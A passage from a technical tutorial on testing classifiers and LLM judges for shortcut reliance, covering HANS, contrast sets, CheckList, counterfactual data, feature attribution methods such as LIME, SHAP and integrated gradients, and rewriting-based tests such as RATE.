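| Lexical overlap: a premise implies any sentence made from its words. | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: a premise implies any unbroken run of its words. | "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not imply "The lawyer danced". | 99% | 4% |
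| Constituent: a premise implies any complete phrase inside it. | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not imply "The actor slept". | 98% | 16% |

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in either order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, as in "The book read the student". They also used only verbs that occurred in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the training data, since a model might otherwise fail because it didn't know the verb.

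BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's ordinary test but averaged only about 55% over the six HANS figures, which by itself would look like guessing. Splitting the items by whether the rule works shows that BERT almost always answered that the premise implied the hypothesis. Crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of item, getting 75% right where the premise implied the hypothesis and 77% where it didn't. Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

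Training on MultiNLI did little to penalize BERT for relying on the lexical-overlap rule, since 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data, BERT scored close to 100% on all six groups.

These scores are old, and they come from models trained specifically on MultiNLI. Making a model larger was not enough to fix the problem, at least a few years ago. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a comparison in which GPT-3, after the same kind of training, did about as well on HANS as the much smaller RoBERTa. An LLM judge that works from instructions has had no such training, so HANS scores from that period are a poor guide to how it will do. A judge trained on a narrow set of verdicts is more like BERT in this respect.

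### Contrast sets

HANS requires a tester to identify the shortcut in advance. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a test that requires only knowledge of the task. Experts make small edits to an ordinary test item, and most of these edits change the correct answer. The edits leave most of the item unchanged, including any artefacts, so a model that relies on those artefacts will tend to repeat its original answer.

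The formal definition starts with a test item *x* and a measure of distance *d* between inputs. The local decision boundary around *x* is the set of all nearby inputs together with their correct labels:

{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε}.

A contrast set *C*(*x*) is a sample from this set. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if its answer *ŷ* equals the correct label *y*′ for every member. Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets on which the model is consistent, and the published figures include the original item as a member. Gardner and colleagues did not find a useful formula for *d* in language, so the experts judged what counted as a small edit.

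They recommend that the people who built a data set write its contrast sets, since they know best which abilities it should test. The writers should not look at a model's answers while editing, because their edits would drift towards that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 took 17 to 50 hours. The researchers wrote contrast sets for ten data sets and tested one strong model of the time on each. The scores are percentages, but the measures differ between rows.

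| Data set and task | Original items | Edited items | Whole sets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP: counting and arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
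| MATRES: which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Quoref: who or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES: applying a described effect to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The UD English result shows a flaw that ordinary tests can miss. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser almost never changed its answer when the end of the sentence changed. It seems to have linked the phrase to the same earlier word regardless of what followed "with". An ordinary test set would rarely contain both sentences, so the parser could score well by choosing the more common link.

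The edited items could have been harder than the originals. To check this, researchers who had not written the edits answered items from four of the data sets. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM and 3.0 on ROPES. On Quoref they fell by 6.8, so difficulty may account for part of the model's 15-point drop there.

Suppose an expert makes a small edit to each of 100 test items that reverses the correct verdict. A classifier judges 90 of the originals correctly, but gets both versions right in only 45 of the 100 contrast sets. It therefore got the edited version wrong for half of the 90 items it had judged correctly. If its errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 10% on both versions, it would have gotten both right in about 81 sets. A classifier that relied entirely on a shortcut unaffected by the edits would get both right in none, because it would give both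 versions the same verdict.

Consistency tends to fall as sets grow, because one error makes the whole set count as wrong. If errors are independent, a classifier that is 90% accurate gets 81% of sets of two right but only 59% of sets of five. Comparisons of consistency between data sets should therefore account for set size. Gardner and colleagues also warn that contrast sets can show that a model goes wrong near a test item, but not that it would handle every edit, because each set tests only a few.

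### Edits that should not change the verdict

A contrast set mostly contains edits that should flip the verdict. When there are only two labels, a classifier could do well on these by changing its answer after every edit, so a test also needs edits that should leave the verdict unchanged. A classifier that never changed its answer would pass all of these added edits but fail all the ones that should flip the verdict.

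CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, makes this distinction explicit. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city's name with another in a complaint about an airline. A directional test makes a change with a known effect, such as adding an insult to the complaint, which should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. CheckList also includes simple tests of a single ability, similar to unit tests in software. Which changes belong in which test depends on the developer's standard.

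Both kinds of edit reveal weaknesses in more recent models. Gu and colleagues took 40 medical questions and replaced each picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to read. They also shuffled the answer options, which should not affect accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell by nearly six points without the picture but rose slightly with it. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) uses a smaller edit, pairing each medical image with a correct caption and a copy of that caption in which one medical term is wrong.

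### From a candidate to a confirmed shortcut

A partial-input score and errors on a challenge set or contrast set can each point to a possible shortcut. The partial-input score is evidence about the data, and the model may not use the shortcut found there. Errors on the other two sets are evidence about the model, but an error can have several causes, and an edit that reverses the correct verdict often changes several things at once. Confirming a shortcut requires an edit that changes the suspected cue but not the correct verdict.

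Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used edits of this kind to separate a correlation in the data from a model's use of it. In MultiNLI, for example, "never" is much more common in contradictions than elsewhere. An LLM removed such cues from the sentences, and a second LLM checked that the relation between the sentences had survived. Of ten cues that predicted a label in the data, nine affected BERT's verdicts and six affected RoBERTa's. RoBERTa had learned from the same examples but ignored clues to contradiction that BERT used. In a similar test on sentiment classifiers, none of the cues turned out to matter. (The way the system found its candidates belongs with the search for unknown shortcuts.)

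Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on answer options, using 306 medical questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the rest. They edited the options to remove the difference, and ran each version 20 times so that random variation would not be mistaken for an effect. Average accuracy fell by 6.58 points. Because the edit might have just made the questions confusing, they also checked which wrong options the models chose. Models chose the edited wrong option 9.47 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.87 points less often. That is what one would expect if the models favor longer, more detailed options, although the new wording may also have made the edited option more plausible.

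*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) applied the whole sequence to LLM judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and name the step that caused the failure. In one benchmark of 311 logs from a text game, the builders caused each failure by making the agent err at a chosen step. To recognise the error, a judge should have to compare steps. For instance, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, but an earlier step shows that it never found the book.

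The partial-input test showed that finding the faulty step didn't require comparing steps. A simple classifier that scored each step separately found the faulty one in all 311 logs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. In 310 of the logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error, so the even simpler method of picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

To test whether judges used this clue, Xu and Gao added a bland sentence to every later step, which moved the end of the reasoning but not the error. Of the 536 answers in which GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 had correctly named the step at the old stopping point, only one moved to the new stopping point. More realistic reasoning in the later steps lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 4.2 points and Claude's by 9.0, but no answers moved to the last step.

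Two smaller models that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's labels gave very different results. These judges scored between 99.7% and 100% on the original logs. Adding the realistic reasoning lowered the larger model's accuracy by 31 to 36 percentage points and the smaller model's by 98 to 99. Few of their answers moved to the exact new stopping point, but every answer that became wrong pointed to a place after the error. Counting only answers that followed the cue would have missed most of the newly wrong answers, so the tester has to measure accuracy as well.

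A judge might also react to the wording of the faulty step. Xu and Gao paraphrased that step and, because any rewriting can affect a judge slightly, also paraphrased the step before it as a control. Neither change made a clear difference to GPT-4.1 or Claude. This doesn't quite rule out reliance on wording, because the simple classifier still found 273 of 285 errors after the paraphrase, which means much of the cue had survived.

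Taken together, these studies suggest the following set of comparisons for a single suspected cue.

| Version of the input | A judge that relies on the cue | A judge that does the task |
|---|---|---|
| The original, run again | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| Cue removed, correct verdict unchanged | Verdict often changes | Same verdict |
| Equally large rewording elsewhere | Same verdict | Same verdict |
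| Cue moved to a wrong answer | Verdict often changes, perhaps to that answer | Same verdict |
| Correct verdict changed, cue left in place | Same verdict, now wrong | Verdict changes |

Real judges often fall between the two columns, because several reasons can contribute to one verdict. In that case, the size of each change, compared with the first and third rows, is more useful than a yes or no. These edits are easy to make on short inputs, but changing one property of a long answer without disturbing the others is much harder and needs its own methods.

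### Training on the edited examples

If small edits expose a shortcut, training on them might remove it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) tried this in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Crowd workers revised film reviews and SNLI pairs just enough to make a different label correct. Classifiers trained on only the originals or only the revisions did badly on the other set, while classifiers trained on both did well on both. When a worker turns a negative review into a positive one, for example, the film's genre stays the same, so genre no longer helps a classifier trained on both versions predict the label.

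The benefits often failed to carry over to data from other sources. Joshi and He (2022) offer two explanations in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. First, workers change only some of the features that should decide a case. If they reverse reviews mainly by swapping adjectives, a classifier learns to rely on adjectives and may neglect other good evidence because, like irrelevant details such as genre, it stayed the same in both versions. Second, the edits have artefacts too. Workers who keep adding "not" to create contradictions strengthen the link between negation and contradiction, which a developer might want to break.

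The HANS experiments showed similar limits. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra training data, BERT handled some of them well but scored 0% on passive sentences that did imply the hypothesis. It had probably learned from the passives still in the training data that passive sentences never imply the hypothesis. They also tested BERT, after the full extra training, on a different data set, whose sentences make comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. On pairs where the first sentence did not imply the second, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% if the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% if they were long. A developer who trains on edited examples should therefore keep entire types of edit for testing, because success on new examples of a familiar type may show only that the model has learned that type.

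## Tracing a verdict to parts of the input with feature attribution

To confirm that a model relies on a shortcut, a developer has to edit a cue they already suspect. Feature attribution can help find such cues. It scores each part of the input by its influence on a single verdict. A developer can display the scores as coloured words or, for a picture, as a heatmap.

### Three ways to calculate the numbers

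Suppose a classifier scores film reviews, with positive scores for praise, and one review reads "Spielberg film: not bad". The classifier adds 1 point for the director's name, which is a shortcut, and ignores "film". "Not" scores −1 by itself and "bad" scores −3, but together they score +2. If *s*, *n* and *b* equal 1 when "Spielberg", "not" and "bad" are present and 0 when they are absent, then

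score = *s* − *n* − 3*b* + 6*nb*,

and the whole review scores 3.

Measuring each word's influence by deleting it on its own can count the same effect twice. Deleting "Spielberg" lowers the score by 1 point, deleting "not" lowers it by 5, and deleting "bad" lowers it by 3. These drops add up to 9, three times the actual score, because deleting either "not" or "bad" breaks the phrase they form together.

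**Local surrogate models.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. LIME makes many copies of the review with random words missing and records the classifier's score for each copy. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, then fits a linear model *g* with one coefficient per word. The coefficients are the attributions. Formally, LIME chooses the *g* that minimises

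Σ<sub>z</sub> π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*), with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

Here *f*(*z*) is the classifier's score for copy *z*, *D* is the distance between that copy and the original *x*, σ controls how fast the weights fall with distance, and Ω keeps the number of words in the explanation small. For pictures, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

The choice of σ can change a word's score. When LIME uses all 16 versions of the review, "bad" gets 0 if σ is very large, because every version counts equally, and 3 if σ is very small. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that comes from fitting LIME's model.

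**Shapley values.** This method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. It adds the words one at a time in every possible order and averages what each word contributes when it arrives. For *M* words, the value of word *i* is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ],

where *S* runs over every set of words that leaves out *i*. In half of the orders, "not" arrives before "bad" and changes the score by −1. In the other half, it arrives after "bad" and raises the score by 5, so its value is (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2. "Bad" contributes −3 before "not" and +3 after it, so its value is 0.

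Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among methods that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers sum to the score (plus a starting value), absent features get zero, and a feature's number never falls when a change to the model leaves that feature's contribution equal or larger in every combination of features. They also derived the weights that make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values. Their method, SHAP, estimates the values from samples because the number of combinations doubles with every word, exceeding a billion at thirty words.

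**Gradients.** A gradient measures how quickly the score changes when an input changes slightly. It is cheap to calculate but misses effects that have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* produced the whole score. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline *x*′, such as a black image, to the actual input:

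IG<sub>i</sub> = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*<sub>i</sub> dα.

In the film review, the baseline has no words, and all four fade in together as α rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for "not" is −1 + 6α, which averages 2, and the gradient for "bad" is −3 + 6α, which averages 0. A real language model converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the calculation runs on those embeddings.

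| Method | Spielberg | film | not | bad | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one word at a time | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Gradient at the full review | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| LIME, very small σ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| LIME, very large σ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Every method finds the shortcut, because the effect of "Spielberg" doesn't depend on the other words. But in three rows, "bad" has an attribution of zero, the same as "film", which the classifier ignores, even though deleting "bad" would lower the score from 3 to 0. An attribution of zero can therefore mean either that a part of the input has no effect or that its effects in different contexts cancel out.

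Shapley values and integrated gradients don't always agree either. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give the first input all the credit, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". They had argued that certain axioms single out integrated gradients, but others have since found counterexamples, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Their paper offers four new sets of axioms. Even when axioms narrow down the choice of method, they can't show that an input with a high attribution is what a developer would call a reason.

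### Snow, email headers and a tag on horse photos

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photos as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same photos. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

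Some of that change may have come from looking at the photos twice, since no comparison group looked twice without seeing explanations. The shortcut was also easy to find. Both mistakes suggested snow as the cue, and nearly half of the students had thought of it before they saw an explanation.

In another of their cases, nobody had planted the shortcut. A classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%). Crowd workers who compared explanations from the two classifiers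 usually picked the one that did better on the websites, while anyone choosing by accuracy on the newsgroup posts would have picked the other.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photos. An older kind of classifier had an average precision of 80.5% at detecting horses, and a neural network had 81.6%. The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through a model and divides it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos had a copyright tag that had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

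They then cut the tag out of the photos, which weakened the older classifier's verdict considerably but left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

People first found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work by shrinking the heatmaps to a common size and grouping similar ones. For horses, the groups corresponded to four strategies: detecting a horse and rider, detecting hurdles and other riding equipment, detecting the tag in upright photos, and detecting the tag in wide photos. The same procedure revealed a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that made each photo square, which was usually plain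 blue because the edges of those photos showed sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

### Heatmaps that ignore the model

A heatmap can look right just because it traces the objects in a picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that reflects the network should change. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

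Plain gradient maps changed in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that uses no trained model.

The result for integrated gradients was less clear. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the map still showed the outline of a bird, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. Someone judging the map by eye could easily have missed that its positive and negative values were scrambled, and that its correlation with the original map had fallen to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

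*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the task. In pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the right object and passed the test. This result weakens the case against guided backpropagation. It also means that developers should run the check on their own model and task, since a method that passes elsewhere may fail there.

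### When the user doesn't know what to look for

In the husky and horse cases, the cue was visible and the explained photos contained it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods without these advantages in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted one of three signals in a single class of training pictures: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds.

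The researchers counted a model as relying on a signal only if it switched to the associated class more than 85% of the time when they added the signal to a picture. They counted a model as clean only if it switched less than 10% of the time. They then tested four attribution methods and two other kinds of explanation: concept activation, which measures how much a verdict depends on a user-defined concept, and training-point ranking, which lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

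Attribution could pick out the tag and the stripes in pictures that contained them, but it was not reliable for the blur. Concept activation also did poorly on blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly. Training-point ranking brought up more training pictures with the planted signal, including blur, but only if the user started from a picture that contained it. When the user didn't know the signal, none of the three approaches could conclusively detect that a model relied on it.

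Attribution also raised false alarms. The researchers scored how closely the heatmap for each tagged picture matched an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical.

| Attribution method | Bone age: model uses the tag | Bone age: clean model | Dogs: model uses the tag | Dogs: clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
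| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the clean model's maps resembled the ideal tag map almost as much as the maps from the model that used the tag did, and with plain gradients they resembled it more. A developer who saw only the clean model's maps might wrongly conclude that the model relied on the tag.

In a separate experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. When the classifier relied on such a signal, people who saw no explanations gave a median rating of 4. In the group without a warning, each kind of explanation lowered the median to 3, the midpoint of the scale. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and saw concept activation results.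 People who saw training-point rankings also gave clean models a median rating of 3, so some of the caution was indiscriminate.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to the similarity measures. In a simple task with drawn shapes, they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise. The noise still scored 0.965 for pointing to a known signal, while a perfect explanation scored 1. The similarity measures may therefore have caused some of the apparent false alarms in the table.

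They instead trained a second classifier to predict, from an explanation alone, whether the model that produced it uses a planted signal. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on models left out of its training, so 0.5 means the explanations contain no usable information. For each signal, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that didn't, and set aside 30 of each for testing.

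| Planted signal | Heatmaps | Influential training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Noise over the whole picture | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

For pictures of the affected class that did not contain the signal, heatmaps still scored between 0.84 and 0.90. This answers the 2022 study, because the heatmaps contained the information even where a person would have had nothing obvious to notice. But Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't perceive it. Their second classifier detected it after training on dozens of models with the same planted signal, but a developer who has one model and doesn't know what the signal might be can't train a classifier that way.

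### Scoring the words an LLM judge reads

The same calculations work on an LLM judge, since its verdict is also a token, a word or piece of a word to which the model assigns a probability. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, do this in order to train a model. A judge reads a question *x*, an answer *o* and a criterion *c*, and returns a verdict token *z*, either "True" or "False". The score of the answer's *t*-th token, whose embedding is **e**<sub>t</sub>, is

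*b*<sub>t</sub> = **e**<sub>t</sub> · ∇<sub>**e**<sub>t</sub></sub> log *p*(*z* | *x*, *o*, *c*).

Each token's score approximates how much the log-probability of the verdict would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero. One backward pass through the judge gives the scores for every token. Zhang and colleagues convert the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, then divide the reward for the answer among the tokens in those shares.

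On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring rubrics, a small model scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 after training with one reward for the whole answer, and 44.5 with the divided reward. Scoring tokens by the size of the gradient alone gave 38.0 to 38.7, which is worse than using one reward for the whole answer.

The improvement suggests that the scores contain useful information about the judge, but it doesn't show that the judge's reasons were acceptable. If a judge favours reassuring filler, this method will direct the reward towards the filler. The score uses a single gradient at the finished answer, so it can miss effects that have levelled off. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) also gives every token in a step the same baseline reward, to limit the damage from attribution errors.

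For a judge that compares two answers, a developer could attribute the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verdicts to the input tokens. *GrAInS* (2025) applies integrated gradients to this kind of difference to study a model's preference between two outputs. Removing the tokens with the highest positive scores weakened the preference, and removing those with the most negative scores strengthened it.

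Gradient methods need access to the judge's weights, which companies rarely give for their best models. If the judge writes a rationale first, a gradient taken from the verdict back to the answer normally treats the rationale as fixed and misses any influence that passed through it. LIME and SHAP need only the judge's outputs, but they have to run the judge many times. For each pairing of model and data set, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) needed about 110,000 model calls to explain 250 rows of financial data, or roughly 440 calls per row.

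Few studies seem to have tested whether attribution finds the reasons that actually drive LLM judges' verdicts. One of the closest, *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), covers rubric-based scoring of teaching from classroom transcripts. It compares SHAP values from smaller language models with LLMs' own rankings of the sentences that mattered, and checks both by deleting sentences.

The usual way to test an attribution is to delete parts of the input. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses the two standard tests, in which removing the highest-scoring words should change the prediction and keeping only those words should preserve it. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), LIME and SHAP both did better on such tests than scoring words by deleting them one at a time, as expected when words interact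 the way "not" and "bad" do. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that deletion may lower the model's score just because the damaged input looks unlike anything in the training data.

Attribution methods can also be biased. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines six methods on two language models for preferences for particular words and positions. In an audit of a judge for position bias, a pattern in the heatmaps could therefore come from the attribution method instead of the judge.

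### Length, tone and structure have no location

The larger problem is that many suspected shortcuts in judging are properties of a whole answer, such as length. Suppose a judge gives 0.01 points for every word and an extra 0.5 for a correct date. A 300-word answer with the date scores 3.5, and a 100-word answer with the same date scores 1.5. The longer answer wins by 2 points, all because of its length. Yet Shapley values would give the date 0.51 and every other word 0.01, so both heatmaps would highlight the date and barely mark the other words.

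Tone is difficult for a different reason. A judge may favour an answer because it contains no hedging, but attribution can't highlight words that aren't there. Under Lundberg and Lee's second property, absent features get zero by design. Structure has a similar problem, because deleting words one by one doesn't show what would happen if the same paragraphs came in a different order. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this kind of limit in 2016, noting that if a model labels every sepia photo "retro", no selection of patches can explain why.

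Even when a heatmap marks a place, it doesn't show which property of that place mattered. In the earlier example of the nervous presenter, a highlighted bullet point could mean that the judge responded to the advice, the sympathetic wording or the bullet formatting. Likewise, marking the blurred backgrounds would not have shown that blur was the problem. Methods that examine a model's internal activations, such as sparse autoencoders, can look for properties that have no location in the text.

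LIME and SHAP let a developer define the parts differently, so that "uses bullet points" or "is over 200 words" counts as one feature that is present or absent. But the developer then has to think of the feature and produce a version of the answer without it, which is already an editing experiment.

Attribution is most useful for generating hypotheses before such an experiment. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, on LLMs that write optimisation algorithms. Attribution suggested that the example code in the prompt and its accompanying instructions influenced the output most. The researchers then changed the example code and found that they could steer what the models wrote.

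A developer might notice that heatmaps of an AI judge's verdicts highlight the words "board-certified cardiologist" in many winning answers. The heatmaps can't show whether the judge is responding to the credential or to better medical advice that tends to accompany it. Removing the credential but leaving the advice unchanged would help separate the two. If no words stand out, the developer still has to test for the effects of length, tone and order, because a heatmap would probably look much the same whether or not the judge relied on them.

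## Testing a judge of open-ended answers by rewriting them

Deleting the words "board-certified cardiologist" from an answer doesn't change the medical advice. But making the answer politer or less confident means rewriting most of its sentences, which nearly always changes other things too. When an LLM makes an answer blunter, it may also cut a caveat or correct a spelling mistake, and any of these changes could affect the judge's verdict.

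LLM judges are also noisy. Many of them sometimes give a different verdict when they see the same answer twice, so a verdict that changes after a rewrite might have changed anyway. A rewriting test has to deal with both problems, and it usually has five steps:

1. Name the property precisely. "Politer" could mean adding thanks or softening criticism, and these are different tests.
2. Rewrite each answer so that it gains or loses the property, usually by telling an LLM to change nothing else.
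3. Check the rewrites, and discard those that failed to change the property or that changed the correct verdict.
4. Run the judge on both versions and compare the results.
5. Measure how much the judge's verdicts change when the property stays the same, and allow for that.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, offer a way to correct for the side effects of rewriting. They developed it for reward models, but it also works for judges that compare two answers. They want to estimate the average effect of a property on the score:

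effect = E[*R*(*x*, *y*(1)) − *R*(*x*, *y*(0))].

Here *R* is the score, *x* is the prompt, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. The versions *y*(1) and *y*(0) of an answer differ only in whether they have the property. We can observe only one version, because a real answer is either polite or not.

If the polite answers in a data set also have fewer typos than the blunt ones, the difference between the two groups' average scores will include the effect of typos. A developer can avoid this problem by having an LLM rewrite each answer to change its politeness, then comparing the scores of the two versions. But any other changes the LLM makes will appear in only one version, so they can also affect the comparison.

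Suppose a polite answer scores 8.0 and its blunt rewrite scores 6.5. The naive estimate of the effect of politeness is 1.5 points. The developer then has the LLM make the blunt version polite again, and the result scores 7.2. It is as polite as the original but scores 0.8 points less, so the rewriting itself seems to have lowered the score, perhaps by dropping a useful example. The 7.2 and 6.5 versions are both LLM rewrites, so comparing them gives a corrected effect of 0.7 points, less than half the naive estimate.

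If Re(*y*, 1) is a rewrite that adds the property and Re(*y*, 0) is one that removes it, RATE's estimate for an answer that has the property is

*R*(*x*, Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(*x*, Re(*y*, 0)).

For an answer without the property, the LLM adds it and then removes it again. The average effect can differ between answers that originally had the property and those that didn't, so a developer may want to report the two averages separately.

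The correction assumes that the LLM's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score in the same way whether or not the property is present. If the LLM drops an example when it makes an answer blunt but invents a new one when it makes an answer polite, the 0.7 includes the value of the new example. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a property to one answer, removes it from another, and checks whether the two directions agree.

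To validate the method, Reber and colleagues needed properties whose true effect they knew. One was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, corrected typos without being told to. In one example, the original scored −7.6 and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with a single rewrite implied that starting with a vowel lowered the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gave an effect of zero. As they added more typos, the estimates from the single rewrite and the comparison of averages became increasingly negative, but RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

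They also measured the effect of a review's length on a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative. This effect should be close to zero as well. They changed the mix of reviews until every long one was positive and every short one negative. The estimate from comparing averages changed with this correlation and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, but RATE's estimate hardly changed.

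On real reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than a comparison of averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice for the method cost about $60.

### The noise floor

Suppose a harmless edit flips a judge's verdict on 11% of items, and running the judge again on the unedited items flips 8%. An edit with no effect would also flip about 8%. With 100 items, the standard error of the 3-point difference is about 4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. With 2,000 items, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points, so the edit probably has some effect, but most of the flips are still noise.

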